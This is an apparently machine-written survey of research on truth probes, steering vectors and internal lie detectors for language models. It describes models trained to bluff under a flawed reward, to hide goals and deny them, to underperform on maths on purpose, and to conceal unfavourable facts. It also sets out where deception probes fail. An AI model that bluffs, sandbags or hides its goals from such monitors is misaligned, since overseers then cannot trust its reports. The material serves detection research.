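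At layer 40, every statement's score should move by the same amount, *α*(*w*·*v*), and any other result would suggest a bug. At later layers, if the aether claim rose no more than the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, the vector would have raised scores in general. If the aether claim rose much more and the natural selection claim kept its high score, the model would have moved towards Darwin's view. If all the scores moved closer together, steering would have weakened the truth signal the probe measures.

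One more control would help. The experimenters could remove the part of the vector that lies along the truth direction:

*v*⊥ = *v* − [(*w*·*v*)/|*w*|²]*w*

This version does not change the truth scores at layer 40, so any change at layer 56 must come from the computation in between. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of that change any disturbance would cause. Giving the model the physics problem about the aether while the vector is still applied would then test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

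### Side effects on facts and hallucination

Changes in accuracy give a rough idea of what steering does to factual knowledge when there are no truth probes. Siu and colleagues' benchmark, first released as SteeringControl, measures such side effects in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five steering methods to suppress refusals or reduce bias or hallucination, then tested the models on 18 datasets. They measure success as the share of a model's original errors that steering removes, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% counts as 50%.

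Hallucination was hard to steer. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the vectors had almost no effect in Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50% over its unsteered level. This difference between models is hard to reconcile with a single "truthfulness" control that works in all of them.

Their other hallucination test measures whether a reply is faithful to a supplied text. In one part, the text contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model must answer from the text anyway. A model can therefore be scored as hallucinating less when it says something false about the world. If steering raises this score, that may be evidence that the model follows the text more closely, but it may be little evidence about truth.

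Siu and colleagues found that steering changed scores on reasoning tests by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour they targeted. Flattery and other social behaviours changed far more, with losses of up to 76%. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination also shifted political opinions, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. So a steering vector can change which claims a model endorses while barely affecting its competence.

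The figures for ordinary steering may understate what a strong vector does. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed next-word probabilities too much on harmless prompts. Without that filter, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better, but the side effects often more than doubled.

### When a perfect detector is a poor control

If pushing a model's activations along a truth direction doesn't change its answers, that could mean the model doesn't use that direction, rather than that it lacks the information. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can detect information that doesn't reliably control the model's answers. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, for example "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 on, a linear probe distinguished the two kinds of question with an AUROC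 of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

The difference-of-means direction also separated the two groups perfectly. When Galeone and colleagues pushed along it, the model refused less often and invented more.

Two other directions came from the weights that turn activations into words. One pointed towards cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and the other towards refusals such as "cannot". The angle between them was about 83 degrees (cosine 0.12). Pushing activations along the cautious direction cut the rate of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%.

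They then rotated the cautious direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tried it on 115 new questions:

| Questions | No steering | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real things | 0 of 55 wrongly refused | 1 of 55 wrongly refused |

The gain is real, but the rotation may not have caused it. In a smaller trial with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals, the 15-degree rotation 90% and the full 90-degree rotation 80%, differences of one or two questions. The larger test didn't include the unrotated direction.

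The angle also doesn't predict what steering will do. Galeone and colleagues found that two directions that each detected invented things almost perfectly were about 83 degrees apart. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar angle between caution and refusal, and it refused every question about an invented thing without any steering. Their probe also detects whether a name is familiar, which isn't the same as whether a statement is true.

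The effect of steering also depends on the layer and method. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of how models represent a speaker's intentions, the difference-of-means direction failed to steer at the layer where probes read best, but steering with a classifier's weights worked at a later layer. Marks and Tegmark had found that the difference of means worked better for steering truth. Because the intentions study changed the layer and the type of direction at the same time, we can't tell which change made the difference.

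*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers a more useful guide to when steering works. Billa applied each model's final word-prediction step to its intermediate layers and measured how well this revealed a concept. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, this measure predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering may need information to be close to the form the model uses to produce words, which a truth probe does not require.

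In Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game, too, steering along the direction that recovered the secret bit perfectly hardly changed the reward-trained model's answers. But that model never gave a rival a truthful answer before steering, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the bit.

### A shifted prior or new evidence

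Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for combining vectors with prompts. In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is how likely a hypothesis seems before the evidence arrives. Here the hypothesis is that the model should answer as a certain persona. Steering shifts the prior, while examples in the prompt supply evidence. If *p* is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, then

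log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* + *aα* + *γN*^(1−*δ*)

The left side is the log-odds of the persona's answer. On the right, *b* is the starting level, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, *N* is the number of examples, *γ* is their strength, and *δ* makes each further example count for less.

Take invented values of *b* = −4, *a* = 2, *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities of a persona-like answer:

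| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

With one unit of steering, reaching 50% takes 16 examples instead of 64. Near 50%, a small change in the vector or the prompt can alter behaviour sharply.

The main test used five personas, including a psychopath and a narcissist, and up to 128 examples. For each persona, Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The team fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the average answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. Predictions of how many examples it would take before the model switched to the persona correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers.

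This is strong evidence that the two effects add, within limits. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini. The fit also doesn't show that a vector changes a prior. Priors and evidence add in log-odds, so a vector that supplied a fixed amount of extra evidence would produce the same curve. And "belief" here means readiness to give the persona's answer to statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", which aren't facts about the world that a truth probe could check.

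If truth scores followed the same rule, a vector would shift every claim's score in the same direction and by the same amount in log-odds. Evidence in a prompt could favour some claims over others, which is closer to what happened in the chakra conversation. But with a single value of *a*, the formula can't describe the vector that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" after one conversation and "No" after another, because under the formula a conversation can add to a vector's effect but not reverse it.

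## Does training for a reward or a belief change what is represented as true?

A steering vector leaves a model's weights alone, and at the layer where researchers add it, every truth score moves by the same amount. Training changes the weights, so each statement's activations can move differently. If a statement's vector goes from *h* to *h*′, the score of a frozen probe changes by

*w*·(*h*′ − *h*)

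and this depends on the statement. The truth direction can rotate at the same time. A changed score may therefore mean that the model represents the statement differently, or only that the old probe no longer fits the model.

If the average true and false statements lie a distance *d* apart, and training turns the line between them by an angle *θ* without changing its length, the gap along a frozen difference-of-means probe's original direction becomes *d* cos *θ*. A turn of 35 degrees leaves 82% of the gap, and a turn of 60 degrees leaves half. The order of the two averages reverses only beyond 90 degrees.

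### How far ordinary training turns a direction

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with chat versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. They trained truth probes on five sets of simple statements and tested them on a sixth. On the activations of Llama's chat version, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe.

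The direction that controls refusals changed much more. Removing the chat model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. So this kind of training can greatly change a direction tied to a behaviour it targets while barely changing the one for simple facts.

However, Du and colleagues read the model's activations at the last token of a prompt that asked it to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". At that point, the truth and the answer the model is about to give mostly coincide, so the stable direction could represent either.

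Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied probes for harmful requests in four model families. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The probe direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, yet when the base model's probe was used unchanged, its AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set and 0.053 on another. In the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos also tested models trained only by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward answers more likely. Their activations had hardly changed, so this test doesn't establish whether a probe would still work after a larger change.

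Other frozen probes do drift. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a way to repair them without labels, by running the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and fitting an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, while a pure rotation corrected only about half of the drift. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that a direction separating reasoning from memorisation also rotated after reinforcement learning, and that a refitted probe still worked.

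### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

In these studies, nobody set out to change what the model represents as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to do exactly that with 24 false claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
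| Event within the period its training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, edits the weights that link a subject to a fact, for example to change the temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

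Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks in which the claim mattered but never appeared. A model that represents 450°F as the normal temperature for cakes should use that figure when writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimating how much bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Prompted and document-trained models usually applied the claims in such tasks, except when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit sometimes implanted one consequence of a claim but didn't produce a coherent picture.

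The other two methods produced different results when the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when they had rejected it. The prompted model went back to the true result, while the document-trained one repeated the false result and its invented margin of 52% to 48%. Document-trained models also kept asserting most claims through four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in no more than 10% of cases.

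A model that was only pretending might pass many of these tests, so the comparisons with pretence matter most. When a false answer would have caused real harm, a model told to pretend that a claim was true abandoned the claim more often than a model trained on documents did, at least for subtle claims and past events. In another version, researchers trained a model on chats that opened with an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. The model no longer asserted the claims once they removed the instruction.

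Merely labeling the training documents as false did little to stop the model from absorbing plausible claims, although it could recognise the documents as false when asked. Slocum and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that an instruction to pretend lets training change a role-playing part of the model without changing its ordinary answers. Similarly, training on insecure code doesn't make a model broadly malicious if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code.

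### Why the inverse cube law stays brittle

The document-trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. In general, models abandoned egregious false claims much more often when they had to criticise a text or choose between full descriptions of the true world and the false one.

A claim's plausibility before training was a good predictor of how well the training worked. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and on most tests this explained close to 60% of the variation in success between claims. More varied documents also helped with implausible claims. For an invented programming convention, belief measured from open-ended answers was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but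 50% after equally long training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

One likely reason is that many other facts depend on the law of gravity. The documents can replace the statement of the law, but the lengths of the planets' years, the tides and many worked examples still fit the inverse-square law. When a question brings up those facts, the model can use them to reject the claim. The claim that a golfer turned down a contract doesn't conflict with a comparable set of facts.

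*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also finds that document training implants some beliefs but not others, and that it fails more often for implausible claims. It adds that checking whether the training worked requires much the same methods as checking what a model believes without such training. Researchers therefore have to test whether the model believes an implanted claim before using it as an example of a known belief.

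### Two probes for an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues trained a first set of truth probes on the edited 70-billion-parameter model, using ordinary facts such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. For each false claim they had tried to implant, they ran the model twice on a multiple-choice question, once with the false answer filled in as its reply and once with the true answer. They counted the claim as implanted when the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. This usually happened after both prompting and document training, except with egregious claims.

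The probe's reading for prompted claims can't be a measure of settled belief, because the prompted model abandoned the same claims under mild pressure. The airline questions don't separate truth from the model's own answer, so the probe may have learned to track the answer. If so, its readings would reverse after a convincing prompt or document training even if the model's representation of the facts hadn't changed. When the prompt included the warning about false training, the probe's readings fell more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones, in line with the models' answers.

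In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising traces of synthetic documents. It still caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

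Neither outcome settles what the model believes. If the probe misses a falsehood, that result comes from only one linear probe, at one layer, trained on a few dozen topics. A falsehood that the probe detects may differ from true statements in some way besides being false. When the researchers broke a similar probe down into features, some responded to false claims, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something sounded. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to the unusual tone of the documents from which the model learned the claims.

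### A reward that pays for bluffing

A model trained for a reward gets it for some answers and not for others, but isn't told that anything is true. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. The model should give a proof if it answers "derivable", and if it answers "underivable", it should list everything that does follow, to show that the goal is not on the list.

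The reward had a deliberate flaw. It gave a smaller amount for "derivable" even without a valid proof, much as a set of tests might pass a faulty program. Suppose the reward is 0.6 for such a bluff, 0.62 for a valid "underivable" list and nothing for an invalid one. Before this training, 77% of the model's lists were valid, so an honest attempt would get 0.77 × 0.62, or about 0.48, on average, while a bluff would always get 0.6. In runs where the rewards for a bluff and a valid list had this ratio, the share of underivable puzzles that the model answered honestly fell from about 99% to zero. When the average reward was instead 25% higher for honest attempts than for bluffs, that share ended at 96% to 98%.

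Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe that distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles with 99% accuracy. In the ten runs that ended in bluffing, the same probe, left unchanged, still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its original cut-off now classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. Refitted probes were at least 97.5% accurate. The probes are unlikely to have relied on superficial cues, because each underivable puzzle was a copy of a derivable one with a single element of one rule replaced.

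Underivable puzzles averaged −9 to −18 in runs that stayed honest and +2 to +13 in the bluffing runs. As an illustration, if −14 is 0 on the calibrated scale and +24, a typical score for derivable puzzles, is 1, then a rise from −14 to +8 is a calibrated lift of 22/38, or 0.58. That is larger than the lifts Sturgeon and colleagues found for atrocity denial in misaligned models, yet the bluffing model's scores still separate the two kinds of puzzle almost perfectly. A large lift alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has come to treat a falsehood as true.

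Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing model still represents the truth but no longer reports it. The probes show that it still distinguishes derivable puzzles from underivable ones, but it is less clear that the score measures truth. The probe read the last token before the answer, and it came from a model that answered almost every puzzle correctly, so the truth and the coming answer almost always matched. A probe that measured how strongly the model leans towards "derivable" would have given much the same results. If training strengthens that leaning on every underivable puzzle, their scores can cross the cut-off and still stay below those of the derivable puzzles.

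Jayabahu's game avoids this ambiguity by including trials in which the truth differs from the answer called for. There too, the secret bit stayed readable after reward training.

### When an old probe fails on a new subject

Those puzzles test a truth probe on the task that the reward changed. A harder case is a deception probe trained beforehand and then applied to topics the reward didn't cover. If its AUROC falls below 0.5, there are three main explanations. The activations may have drifted, so the probe no longer fits. The probe may always have tracked something that merely accompanies deception, such as an instruction to lie. Or the model may now represent its own deceptive conduct as honest.

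Drift alone is unlikely to strongly reverse a difference-of-means probe, because the direction would have to turn by more than 90 degrees, and the largest rotation Sturgeon and colleagues reported was about 70 degrees. A smaller turn could reverse a logistic regression probe, because its weights can already lie at a wide angle to the line between the two averages. If that angle were 70 degrees, a further turn of 25 degrees could be enough.

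An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by combining the affine map with two more tests. The map should be fitted to neutral text, because a map fitted to deceptive examples might remove the change being studied.

| Explanation | Old probe after realignment | Old probe on the original model, where deception and its usual companions come apart | New probe trained on varied examples |
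|---|---|---|---|
| The activations drifted | Works | Works | Works |
| The probe tracked a companion of deception | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The model represents its conduct as honest | Fails | Works | Fails, or relies on some other difference |

The last row would also need behavioural evidence. In a new conversation without the reward, the experimenter could describe someone else doing the same thing and ask the model whether it misleads anyone. A model that no longer represents the conduct as deceptive should answer "no" even there. If it said the conduct was misleading, the probe's failure would need a different explanation.

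### Implanted facts and learned bluffs

The two kinds of training have so far produced different changes. Training on documents about a false world changed how models reasoned about matters several steps away from the false claim, and for plausible claims a truth probe ranked the false answer above the true one. Training with the flawed reward changed the model's answers and moved the underivable puzzles towards the derivable ones, but did not reverse their order.

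A difference in the training signals could explain this. Training on synthetic documents rewards the model for predicting text in which the claim and its consequences are true. The puzzle reward was still highest for a valid proof, so even a model that bluffed on every underivable puzzle benefited from telling the two kinds apart. If every "derivable" answer received the same reward, that benefit would disappear and the distinction might fade. The runs were also short, at 100 to 160 training steps.

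The comparison is also uneven because one result comes from refitted probes on a 70-billion-parameter model with the answer already written in its turn, and the other mainly from a frozen probe on a 3-billion-parameter model before it answers. The bluffing model also wasn't tested with the indirect questions that Slocum and colleagues used. A simple test would be to have it list everything that follows from a puzzle's rules, without asking whether the goal is derivable. If it left the goal off the list and then called the same goal derivable, the reward would have changed only what the model says about the puzzle. If it used an invalid step to add the goal to the list, the bluff would have affected its reasoning too.

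## How well do internal lie detectors work when the model has a reason to lie?

A lie detector that reads a model's activations can work in two ways. A truth check applies a truth probe to what the model has just said and flags any assertion the model represents as false. A deception probe looks for an internal state that accompanies deceiving, whatever the topic.

Take the model that sells a phone with an overheating battery. If both detectors worked exactly as intended, they would give these results:

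| What the model does | Truth check | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the battery safe while representing it as dangerous | Alarm | Alarm |
| Calls it safe because the sales goal has shifted its estimate | No alarm | No alarm |
| Calls it safe as a trained reflex, without aiming to mislead | Alarm, if it still represents the claim as false | No alarm |
| Praises the camera to keep the customer off the subject | No alarm | Alarm |

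A truth check fails when steering changes its reading as well as what the model says. An implanted belief, a conversation like the one about chakras, or a steering vector that pushes every score past the cut-off can do this. A deception probe fails when the model misleads people without entering the state the probe was trained to detect. The model may be playing a character who sincerely holds the false view, or deceiving in a way that was missing from the probe's training data.

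### An early success with a deception probe

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear deception probe on simple facts. Each fact appeared twice, with only the prompt changed: once the model was told to pretend to be an honest person, and once a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each fact, so the probe saw "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the sentence true or false. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

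The original work also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the probe's scores over each answer before setting the cut-off, but the code pooled the token scores from all answers. Pooling gives a 300-token answer thirty times the weight of a 10-token one, so a few short answers with high scores hardly affect the cut-off, though each would be a false alarm. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in a role-playing test instead of 96%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC.

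The probe also wrongly flagged some honest answers as deceptive, especially when the model was writing fiction or playing a role. Its training labels record only which prompt preceded the text, which doesn't separate lying from other kinds of pretence, so the probe may have learned to detect pretence in general.

### Lies under pressure

Natarajan and colleagues tested this kind of probe on ten deception datasets, some from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models stay truthful under pressure. Each MASK example has a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie and a neutral prompt that shows what it says without one. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK's set of known facts, worse than guessing.

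In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats answers as deceptive when they depart from what the role calls for.

The team then trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance (71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B), while the facts and the layer each explained less than 3%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a lie. That is partly true by design, since the probes are never given the end of the sentence. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor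 was varied, and the team tried only three layers.

Prompts that describe a specific kind of deception worked better. A prompt pair about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC on MASK's known facts to 0.697. Some of that gain comes from correcting the direction of the ranking, since simply reversing the standard probe's scores would have given 0.626. Across all ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, the best single alternative averaged 0.721, and choosing the best prompt pair for each dataset averaged 0.797.

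The last figure is optimistic because the team used the labeled test data to choose the best pair. When they chose the best pair on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On MASK's known facts, it usually came first again. In artificial datasets built around 16 known types of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three probes in only eight. Knowing what kind of lie to expect therefore helps, though a detector that scores 0.697 is still weak.

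### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by the four open models being tested. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pressures it to lie.

Its hardest dataset uses questions about hazardous subjects, such as biological weapons. The prompt asks only whether the model knows the answer, in a context that suggests harmful use. A model that has shown it knows may still reply "I do not know the answer," which would be honest if it didn't know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counted 78 lies and 112 honest answers with exactly that wording in the data for Llama 3.3 70B, so someone reading only the transcript would have to guess whether Llama knows the answer.

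The benchmark's standard deception probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar result in Mistral Small 24B, where most types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths tested. A probe trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half scored 0.94 to 0.95.

Those high scores don't prove that the probe detected lying. In the Llama data, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A detector that simply flags every denial would have an AUROC of

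½ + ½ (125/139 − 135/2,000) = 0.916

without reading any activations. A detector that treated every denial as honest would score 0.084. The standard probe's 0.12 is close to that, so its reversal may also be mostly a response to the wording.

A probe trained the same way at Llama's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's cut-off, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The cut-off was set on different material, and the scores for this dataset as a whole fell below it.

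### A persona direction and a knowledge direction

Al Zami and colleagues built two directions without using any labeled lies. The persona direction comes from role-play. The model answers 30 questions in each of 25 roles, such as characters who hide information and characters who share it, and the direction is

*d* = (average activation of the deceptive roles) − (average activation of the honest roles).

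Mahadik and Skapars introduced the method with eight deceptive and seven honest roles. Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that falsely claim not to know an answer, three that truthfully say they don't know, and three that know the answer and give it.

The knowledge direction is meant to capture the difference between falsely and truthfully denying knowledge. The team took 60 general questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as ones about unrecorded private details of real places. After every question, they wrote the same denial into the model's reply, in each of two wordings. They then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The replies are identical across the two sets, so their wording can't produce the difference. But the questions differ, and a simple text classifier could tell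 the two sets apart 95% of the time.

The persona direction mostly responded to the wording of answers. In Llama, a version built from the ten new roles alone was detecting the words "I do not know", so it flagged 88% of the lies in the knowledge dataset and 95% of the honest denials, but almost none of the honest claims to know.

To remove the effect of wording, the team compared only lies and honest denials that used the same words. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same answers. The table's last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of these directions exceeded.

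| Model | Persona direction, average over all datasets | Best persona direction, same words | Knowledge direction, same words | Random directions, same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.899 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.441 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.762 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.900 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat the random ones in Llama and Mistral, narrowly beat them in Qwen, and failed to beat them in Gemma, where the comparison had only 34 lies. Even in Llama, an ordinary deception probe at the same layer did about as well, scoring 0.779. A lie and an honest denial necessarily answer different questions, so the result could partly reflect the subject of the question rather than the model's knowledge.

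The persona direction did worse than ordinary probes on Qwen, and the reason is still unknown. Weak role-play seemed a likely cause, because a judge rated only 28% of Qwen's role-play replies as fully in character. New prompts raised that share to 69%, but the direction still did worse than the probes.

Al Zami and colleagues also steered Llama with the persona direction, adding it at the middle layer in 27 scenarios that gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. The average disclosure score, where 1 means that the model revealed the fact, fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Two random directions had no such effect. The persona direction therefore influences whether the model conceals something, but the steered replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the effect may work through style. The test used only one answer per scenario, scored by a single AI reader.

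Adding the persona and knowledge scores gave a higher average AUROC than a standard probe at the same depth in all four models, though both methods were near chance in Qwen. The combination did less well on data from Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection contest. Al Zami and colleagues estimate that it would have come 16th of 30 on the datasets they could use, with an average of 0.657. EleutherAI, which competed, reports that the organisers' three baseline probes averaged 0.565 to 0.644 on the validation data. Its own entry reached 0.945, mainly by having another model check the facts and the suspect model judge its own transcript.

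### One lie in a thousand answers

A detector in regular use needs a low rate of false alarms, and an average AUROC near 0.9 doesn't show that it can catch most lies at such a rate. Al Zami and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each dataset so that each detector flagged 1% of honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of any model's lies.

Suppose a model lies in one of every 1,000 answers. For 100,000 answers, the best of these results would give:

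| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,046 | 98,954 | 100,000 |

Only 47 of the 1,046 alarms, or 4.5%, are real lies, which is about one in 22. In general, if a fraction *p* of answers are lies, the share of alarms that are correct is

*p* × (share of lies caught) / [*p* × (share of lies caught) + (1 − *p*) × (share of honest answers flagged)].

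Catching more lies only slightly raises the share of alarms that are right. A detector that caught all 100 lies but flagged 1% of honest answers would be right in 9% of its alarms. A detector that caught 47% of lies would have to flag only about one in 2,100 honest answers for half its alarms to be right.

The same detector is more useful where lies are common. If one answer in ten were a lie, 84% of its alarms would be correct. Lies might be that common in an audit where investigators question a model they already suspect. However, the 47% also relies on a cut-off fitted to honest answers from the same setting, and an investigator facing a new kind of lie wouldn't have labeled honest answers from that setting.

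### Do trained liars believe what they deny?

Most of the lies so far came from prompts. Researchers also study model organisms, which are models they train to show a behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden goal and denying it. The researchers know what behaviour they trained, but this may not be enough to label the denials as lies. If a model has learned to output a denial without representing it as false, there is no lie for a detector to find.

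Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the claims they denied. One earlier model had learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When gender mattered only indirectly, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many such models, gave false confessions to four of 22 questions before any special training. In one of them, it said it had a hidden objective.

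The team therefore trained 13 model organisms of its own from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. One organism, for example, reasons that the user is female but that it must deny this, and then denies it. The tests included only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

The training data included the reasoning, so the model might have learned only to recite it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also used tasks that depend on the belief but don't mention it. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use *allée*, the feminine form, when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. Models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks with one base model and 78% with the other. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

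The team tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning. One was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another was a new "Did You Lie" probe, which reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" after someone asks whether it lied. The third used the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. These are the median results for prompted lies and for the trained liars:

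| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did You Lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the trained liars' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the team had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning, which favours this detector.

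The two probes look worse on balanced accuracy than on AUROC, where they score 0.75, because the team set the cut-off using answers to ordinary requests and it no longer fell between the two groups. Probe drift can't explain the decline, because the team retrained each probe on each model organism.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, instead of training it to, the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored at chance (0.50), so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even in a model that hadn't been trained to tell it. The "Did You Lie" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training the model to hide the information seems to have weakened that probe.

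Like any test of this kind, the study leaves out lies that no existing method can expose. To prove that a model organism is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which requires some way of detecting the lie.

### Probes that detect hidden goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion, partly using the same model organisms. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, about half of which contain a statement that the model should recognise as false. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript. For example, the assistant gives a false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes. The last reply is false given the rest of the transcript, so labelling it doesn't require guessing what a particular model believes. The team estimates that fewer than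 1% of the labels are wrong.

Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads six layers across all the tokens of the last exchange. To test a reply, the team adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and runs the model twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". The difference between the probe's two scores measures how strongly the model represents the claim of honesty as false. Subtracting the scores also cancels the effect of anything in the context that raises both equally.

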